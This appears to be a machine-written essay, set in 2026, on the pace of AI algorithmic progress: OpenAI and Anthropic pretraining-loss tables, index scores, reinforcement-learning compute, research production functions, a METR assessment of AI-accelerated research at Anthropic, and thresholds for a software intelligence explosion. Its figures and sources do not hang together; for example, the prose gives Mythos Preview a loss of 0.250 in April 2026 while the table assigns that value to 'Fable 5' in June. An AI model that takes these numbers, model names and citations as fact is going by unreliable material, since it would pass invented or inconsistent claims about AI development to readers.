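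The first two values in the next table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of both companies' charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
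|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

The loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 values, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain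 because there are so few models after that date, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

### Explanations for the faster fall

OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI in quick succession fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used much more compute. The average over the whole period would then be a better guide to the underlying pace than either line. That average, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, is about 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate and a quarter of the recent one. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but it fits the dates well and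 requires no sudden change in how fast researchers make discoveries.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Developers now train their models on more code, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with 19 open-weight reasoning models that have publicly available base models. He measured loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and it made little difference which one he used. This is some evidence against Ord's suspicion, but OpenAI's models may differ from open ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

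A change in how models split text into tokens could also distort the curve. Suppose a model's loss on a file adds up to 270. If the old method splits the file into 300 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If a new method splits it into 270 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, even though the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI switched to a new set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If it doesn't, the switch hid some real progress in the slow period and made the later acceleration look larger than it was. The switch would not explain the fall from GPT-5.3 onwards unless the tokens changed again.

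### Why the loss record does not give an algorithmic gain

A fall in loss shows that effective compute has grown, but the estimated increase depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, meaning that no model could remove it. Suppose the rest of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.1, close to the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers on web text. If the unavoidable loss is 0.2, the rest fell from 0.702 with OpenAI's o3 to 0.561 with its GPT-6.2 Astra, which is equivalent to using about 9 times as much compute. If the unavoidable loss is 0.5, the estimate rises to about 75 times.

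Now suppose that OpenAI used 10 times as much training compute for the newer model. Better algorithms and data would then have contributed a factor of 7.5, rather than nothing as in the first case. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's chart which case is right, because it doesn't show training compute. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

A rough check against GPT-4.5 shows how unreliable such conversions are. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff as saying that the company treated each whole number in the GPT series as a 100-fold increment, so the half-step to GPT-4.5 should be about 10-fold. It lowered the loss by only about 0.034. If every further 10-fold increase brought the same reduction, the fall of 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be worth more than 10,000 times as much compute, which is hard to believe. The new tokens may have hidden part of GPT-4.5's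 gain, or the later models may have learned from data much closer to the test.

### Anthropic's record

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own curve.

| Claude model | Date | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
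| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. It therefore means nothing that Anthropic's losses look much lower than OpenAI's.

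机器之心 says Anthropic's curve became much steeper in 2026. The size of the change depends on which models are included. Loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026 with a loss of 0.250. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 in September, the rate was slightly lower, at 0.017 a year. If the series ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate is 0.043 a year, about double the earlier average. But Anthropic released the earlier models some time after training them, so comparing their release dates with the date of an internal model exaggerates the acceleration.

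Improvements at neighbouring points on the curve may have different causes. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of leading models from public information, guesses in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, while Opus 5.5 is a new model that uses better methods. If he is right, the first improvement came mostly from compute and the second mostly from algorithms.

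### Progress that pretraining loss misses

The three Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months. The mismatch between loss and score was even larger for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained model, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

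These scores come from Anthropic, but outside measurements agree. In the public version of the index, Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and o3 at 147.1, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. It scores the three Sonnets at 130.0, 134.3 and 141.8.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect that stage, and OpenAI says a model also can't lower its loss by reasoning before it predicts.

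Ivanov estimated how much models improve at constant loss. Among the 19 open-weight models, the index score of a model with a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would not show up in a record of loss. That share could be different at the leading companies, which have no better model to distil.

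Index points can be converted into compute only roughly. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, and 23.8 points above it on the public index. Combined with their estimate of the value of compute, k = 0.168, these gaps imply that ten times as much training compute is worth about 8.8 index points. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, scores 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, equivalent to about 6 times as much training compute. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 13 to 16 points higher, depending on the version of the index, which is equivalent to 30 to 60 times as much training compute.

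These factors are probably too uncertain to estimate the gain from reasoning, since k comes from only three families of Llama models. But they do show that the gains missing from the loss record are too large to ignore.

### Why reinforcement learning adds compute as well as technique

Part of this gain came from additional computation rather than algorithms, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate many attempts at each problem.

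Suppose a model with 100 billion weights is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The developer then trains it on its own attempts at a million problems, with 16 attempts per problem and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight, and learning from it takes another 6, so this stage takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of pretraining. If the model improves a lot, most of the improvement comes from the technique. But if the developer scales the stage up 40-fold, it takes 85% as much compute as pretraining did, and the base model's loss still doesn't change. A study that counted only pretraining compute would record the whole improvement as algorithmic progress.

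The stage also uses more chip time than its FLOP count would imply, because memory speed limits token generation here too. The finished model usually generates more tokens before it answers. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more compute at the time of use all arrived within a few months. The best index scores had risen by 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That comparison measures the combined effect of the three changes.

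The benefit also depends on the task. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such tight limits.

The companies seem to have made this jump at different times. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI systems that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. This is reasonable, since each company's pace has about doubled only once. The cause matters for forecasts because automated research might keep accelerating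 progress, whereas a one-time gain from a new training stage would not.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic has not published training compute figures for individual models. However, according to 机器之心, Anthropic's Kaplan and McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and that many used much less. McCandlish later clarified that this limit includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

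Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The conversion above allows a rough test. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, it should add about 6 index points a year. The best scores have been rising by 14 points a year, which leaves 8 points, or 56%, for everything else, including longer answers. If Anthropic's training compute grew only 2-fold a year, compute would account for less than 3 points and everything else for 81%. Kaplan's claim is plausible in both cases, but "dominated" is a fair description only in the second. Anthropic has not published the growth rate needed to tell which case applies.

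Because the statement is qualified by the word "most", Nesov notes, it is consistent with the largest models, those in the Mythos and Fable series, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These models have the highest scores in 2026, so the limit may not apply to the models that matter most for Kaplan's argument.

The limit corrects some outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in an 8-bit format. He now thinks it more likely that they are smaller and were trained in a 16-bit format on the equivalent of half as many chips, which could lower his FLOP estimate by a factor of four. If so, a statistical study that relied on the earlier guess would have overstated these models' compute fourfold and understated the algorithmic gain by the same factor. The new limit is still somewhat ambiguous because Anthropic did not say which number format it counts.

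A limit on the compute used in one training run also leaves out the compute that went into making the run efficient. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since a company needs large amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. Nesov suspects, for example, that one of the Opus models learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If so, the Opus model's FLOP count omits the compute used for its teacher, as with other distilled models.

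### The companies' interests and the missing data

Both companies had reasons to publish their records besides informing research on efficiency. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan argued that such a limit would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's statement about compute also supports its own policy. Since June 2026 it has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold of 10²⁶ looks inadequate if leading models fall below it. These motives probably influenced which figures the companies released, but they don't make the figures false, and publishing the figures gives competitors useful information.

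Loss figures may become less trustworthy if they are used to set a legal or voluntary limit. Kaplan points out that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, and still get an equally good final model. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their earlier models before anyone proposed such a limit, so they had less reason to distort those models' loss figures.

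The index scores also involve choices. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. Anthropic's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about a point below Epoch AI's, but its score for Fable 5 is 169.9, compared with Epoch AI's 162.5. Progress between the two models is therefore 29 points by Anthropic's measure and 21 by Epoch AI's. At 8.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, the choice of index changes the implied gain about tenfold.

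Outside inspectors can see more evidence than the public can, but they can't always publish it. Anthropic gave a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the argument.

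In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers regularly report how they allocate their compute, with outside evaluators checking the numbers. These reports would help, but they would not directly measure algorithmic progress. Davidson suspects that AI companies already measure it every few months, and has asked them to publish the results. If each quarter's recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5, for example, the gains would multiply to about 5-fold over a year. Because each comparison would use a recent reference and known compute, it would avoid most of the guesswork in the outside estimates. The company would still have to state the scale of the tests, since the saving may depend on it.

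## Models of research: whether better algorithms depend on more compute

Companies use compute to find better algorithms, which is why Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The effective-compute identity leaves out this dependence, because it multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency and treats the two as independent. If a laboratory's training compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow 3-fold in a year, each has a log share of 50%. But if the laboratory found its new algorithms only because it had more chips for experiments, none of the 9-fold gain would have happened without those chips.

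Progress in algorithms can depend on compute in three ways. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Some methods save much compute only in large training runs, as with the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The available hardware also influences which ideas people try, which Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

The distinction matters if compute stops growing. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow discovery, but each method found would still save as much compute as before. If gains depend on the size of the training run, researchers might find just as many methods, but each would save less. The hardware lottery affects the direction of research more than its speed.

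In practice, the need for experiments and the need for scale overlap, because testing a method that works only in large runs requires large runs. Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, Ho thinks training on human feedback and training models to reason would both have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

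### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

The classic statement of this dependence is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use increasing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, programs that encoded expert understanding lost to programs that searched many moves ahead. In Go, programs won by combining search with learning from games against themselves. Speech and image recognition also moved from hand-written rules to learning from data. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first but its benefit levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

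Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about algorithms as well as compute, since search and learning are both algorithms. People sometimes read it as saying that only compute matters. Sutton advises preferring the algorithms that improve most as compute grows, even if they look worse on today's computers. If that is right, the credit for the success of search and learning is hard to divide between hardware and algorithms, because these methods might never have overtaken the hand-built ones without cheaper chips.

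The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the networks that became standard in image recognition contain a lot of human knowledge. Their designers arranged the connections so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in an image without learning to do so separately for each position. He also noted that people still had to choose a design for each problem, and that Moore's law was slowing.

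The chess evidence partly supports both of them. Deep Blue won through an enormous search, as Sutton said, but better algorithms later made most of that computation unnecessary. Sutton also chose his examples from successes, so they can't show how much compute the next improvement will need.

### Research labour and experiment compute

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses this one:

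**speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45**

Each quantity equals 1 at the starting point. Doubling both labour and experiment compute makes research go twice as fast, while doubling labour alone makes it go 1.46 times as fast. A function like this, which multiplies powers of its inputs together, is called a Cobb–Douglas function.

Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible. Labour here means how fast every employee works. Doubling the number of employees would help less than doubling their speed, because people have to coordinate.

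The Cobb–Douglas form assumes that extra labour always helps, however little compute there is. A more general formula drops this assumption:

**speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The constant ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb–Douglas form. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, and when it is zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

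| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10× labour, same compute | Speed with 100× labour, same compute | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.1× | 41× | none |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.5× | 13× | none |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and tenfold labour makes research 1 ÷ (0.055 + 0.45), or about 2, times as fast. Even unlimited labour could not make it more than 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast. The Cobb–Douglas prediction is less than twice as high as this one with tenfold labour, but almost six times as high with hundredfold labour, so a modest speed-up today is poor evidence about what would happen if AI systems did all the research. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

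Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If two inputs substitute easily, a company should switch strongly towards whichever gets cheaper. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies greatly increased their compute per researcher, which gives an elasticity of about 2.6. But the companies' largest training runs also grew. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments the companies could run with it at close to the largest scale, the estimate was about zero.

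Those are the top and bottom rows of the table, so the records of four companies barely narrow the range. The choice between the two rows depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. On this evidence, such a limit would not have stopped algorithmic research.

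However, a count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few changes produced most of the gain, so half the innovations could account for much less than half the progress. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. A list of successes may also leave out much of the compute researchers spent on failed ideas.

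### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent test of these models is a METR study of Anthropic, whose researchers now use AI for much of their work. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's records and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

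METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this very uncertain and thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

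Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would take far more than doubling researchers' speed. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each has an exponent of one half, so labour must grow by the square of the 2 to 3 times increase, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally put the speed-up at about 12 times.

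Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs, so doubling overall progress requires algorithmic research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes 5.3 times as much labour. Anthropic had earlier reported a 4-fold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model and wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. If a productivity gain is equivalent to the same increase in labour, a 40-fold gain would make overall progress more than five times as fast, rather than double it. Greenblatt suspected that the 4-fold figure was a looser measure, and put the true gain at about 1.55-fold.

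### Tadepalli's reply about research compute

These calculations assume that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew faster. If AI lets researchers write and test ideas twice as fast, each extra chip becomes more useful, so a sensible company would buy more chips for experiments or move them from other work. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate use of chips.

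In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research, and labour accounts for 55% of that increase on a log scale. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from 80% to 44% (0.55 × 80%). Research compute accounts for 36%, and METR's other causes account for the remaining 20%.

The argument assumes, among other things, that Anthropic responded quickly and that additional compute did not become much more expensive. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold every time the company doubled its compute use. The formula itself gives 2.4-fold. An increase that steep seems unlikely over a long period but is possible when chips are scarce and customers are competing for them.

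Tadepalli's argument relies mainly on Anthropic's incentives, because how much compute the company uses for experiments is not public. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes serving customers. And if research compute was already growing 4-fold a year before October 2025 and continued at that rate, its growth would help explain the progress but not the acceleration.

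METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. AI assistance gave Anthropic more reason to run extra experiments, so the extra compute is arguably one of AI's effects, and 80% could be right. But if a regulator had capped research compute, AI assistance alone would have produced a smaller acceleration. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for predicting the effect of such a cap, and METR's is more useful for predicting what happens as AI assistance improves while companies can still buy chips freely.

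The answer also affects Cotra's estimate. If research compute rose in step with labour, researchers could find better algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast with only 2 to 3 times as much labour, rather than 4 to 9 times as much. Anthropic's AI systems would then be much further from replacing its researchers than Cotra's calculation implies.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too. The size of the speed-up surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute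 by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues made the opposite assumption to Cotra's and left labour out of their main model. They wanted to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI agent completes half of the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, and ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. After an adjustment period of some months,

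**growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experiment compute**

The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as either.

OpenAI's compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the time horizon, and the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of the paper's figures gives a rough estimate of λ/β, which is close to 1. By an ordinary log share, algorithms would therefore account for about half of the growth in effective compute. In this model, though, all of that growth depends on compute, and if compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would also fall towards zero.

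Whitfill and colleagues combined the model with OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

To check part of the theory, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. The comparison supports their assumption about how training compute affects capability, but it doesn't test the more controversial assumption that research speed depends only on experiment compute.

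An appendix adds human labour to the model. Hiring would plausibly slow along with compute, because the same investors pay for both, and in that case the forecast barely changes. AI labour, however, can grow quickly even if a company hires nobody. METR's estimate suggests that this has begun, although if Tadepalli is right, less of the acceleration is evidence against a compute-based model. The slowdown in compute had not reached Anthropic or OpenAI by late 2026, when You estimated that their compute spending was growing 4-fold and 3-fold a year, respectively.

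### The threshold for a software intelligence explosion

If AI systems take over AI research, better algorithms could let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which could then find even better algorithms. A runaway version of this process is called a software intelligence explosion. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt's median guess is that algorithms would raise effective compute a millionfold in the first year after full automation. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year at 15%.

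In most models, the outcome depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. In the simplest model, AI labour is the only input and grows in proportion to efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last when r = 1.5, and 35% more when r = 0.7.

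An explosion is harder to achieve if the compute for experiments is fixed. If research effort follows Greenblatt's formula and only labour can grow, doubling labour multiplies effort by 2^0.55, so the threshold for r rises to 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, research speed eventually reaches a limit, and no value of r can sustain the acceleration. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, an explosion is impossible because AI labour has no effect on research.

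Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it. According to Ho, many of them rely on the older figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress, and replacing it with Ho's best guess of 10× should raise them several-fold. If inputs are unchanged, the formula gives a smaller increase, to about 2.1 times the original estimates, because log 10 is about 2.1 times log 3. Ho also warns that the 10× may partly reflect a recent acceleration, in which case it shouldn't be compared with older data on inputs.

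Accounting for scale dependence lowers estimates of r. If the Transformer's advantage grew because laboratories trained bigger models, a researcher who attributes that growth to research effort will overestimate r. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would be nearly constant, so this source of apparent progress would almost disappear. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than it seemed, although a large group of very capable AI researchers might find methods that don't need more compute.

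### Davidson's fixed-compute calculation

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the correction is probably small, because of how AI companies are likely to measure their progress. In an invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient.

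To remove the effect of bigger training runs, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model.

| Comparison | Compute with 2026 algorithms | Compute needed with 2025 algorithms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2026 scale | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3× |
| At the 2025 scale | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5× |

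Effective compute has grown 10-fold in both accounts, but the split between compute and algorithms depends on which is changed first. If compute is added first, it contributes a factor of 3, and the new algorithms contribute 3.3, measured at the 2026 scale. If the algorithms are changed first, they contribute 2.5, measured at the 2025 scale, and the added compute contributes 4. The order also mattered when a laboratory replaced an LSTM with a Transformer, but here there is a reason to choose one order. An intelligence explosion would improve algorithms without adding much compute, so the 2.5-fold gain is the relevant one.

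Since r depends on a growth rate, the correction multiplies it by log 2.5 ÷ log 3.3, or 0.76. An r of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, still above the simple threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. Many estimates are close to 1, so a correction of about a quarter could decide which side of the threshold they fall on.

Two months earlier, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) had considered a larger correction. It suggested that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and could very plausibly block an explosion. Forethought says Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a correction of roughly that size for the period since 2017.

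The corrections differ mainly because their reference methods differ. Gundlach and colleagues measure progress against an LSTM, while Davidson's company compares its 2026 recipe with its 2025 one, which leaves out the Transformer's growing advantage. Many published estimates of r use the rate from the 2024 study of language models, which covers more than ten years, so a larger correction seems right for them. Davidson's argument for a small correction would be strong if the estimates came from short comparisons like his company's.

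Ho's two adjustments roughly cancel out. Raising algorithmic progress from 3× to 10× a year multiplies r by 2.1, and halving r for scale dependence then brings it almost back to where it started. Using Davidson's factor of 0.76 instead of halving leaves r 1.6 times as high as it started, but that factor comes from made-up numbers. If the 2026 algorithms reduced the compute needed at the 2025 scale by only 1.5-fold, r would fall by two-thirds.

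The smaller training run would measure how useful the 2026 algorithms are with 2025 compute, but not whether researchers could have discovered them with that amount. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to discover, because their advantage becomes too large to overlook. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly outperform an LSTM. If many discoveries happened this way, research at constant compute would slow down more than Davidson's calculation implies.

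Forethought also suggests that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, past rates of discovery are a poor guide to how many remain. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, it might lead to the discovery of many methods that are useless at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Better data might avoid part of the compute bottleneck. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that depend on scale. AI researchers might continue this progress by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. But much of today's improvement comes from collecting work by human experts, and once AI systems surpass those experts, they will have to create better examples themselves. Forethought's article on data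 bottlenecks predicts that this will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Creating the examples would also take a lot of compute, because the AI systems would have to think for longer about each one.
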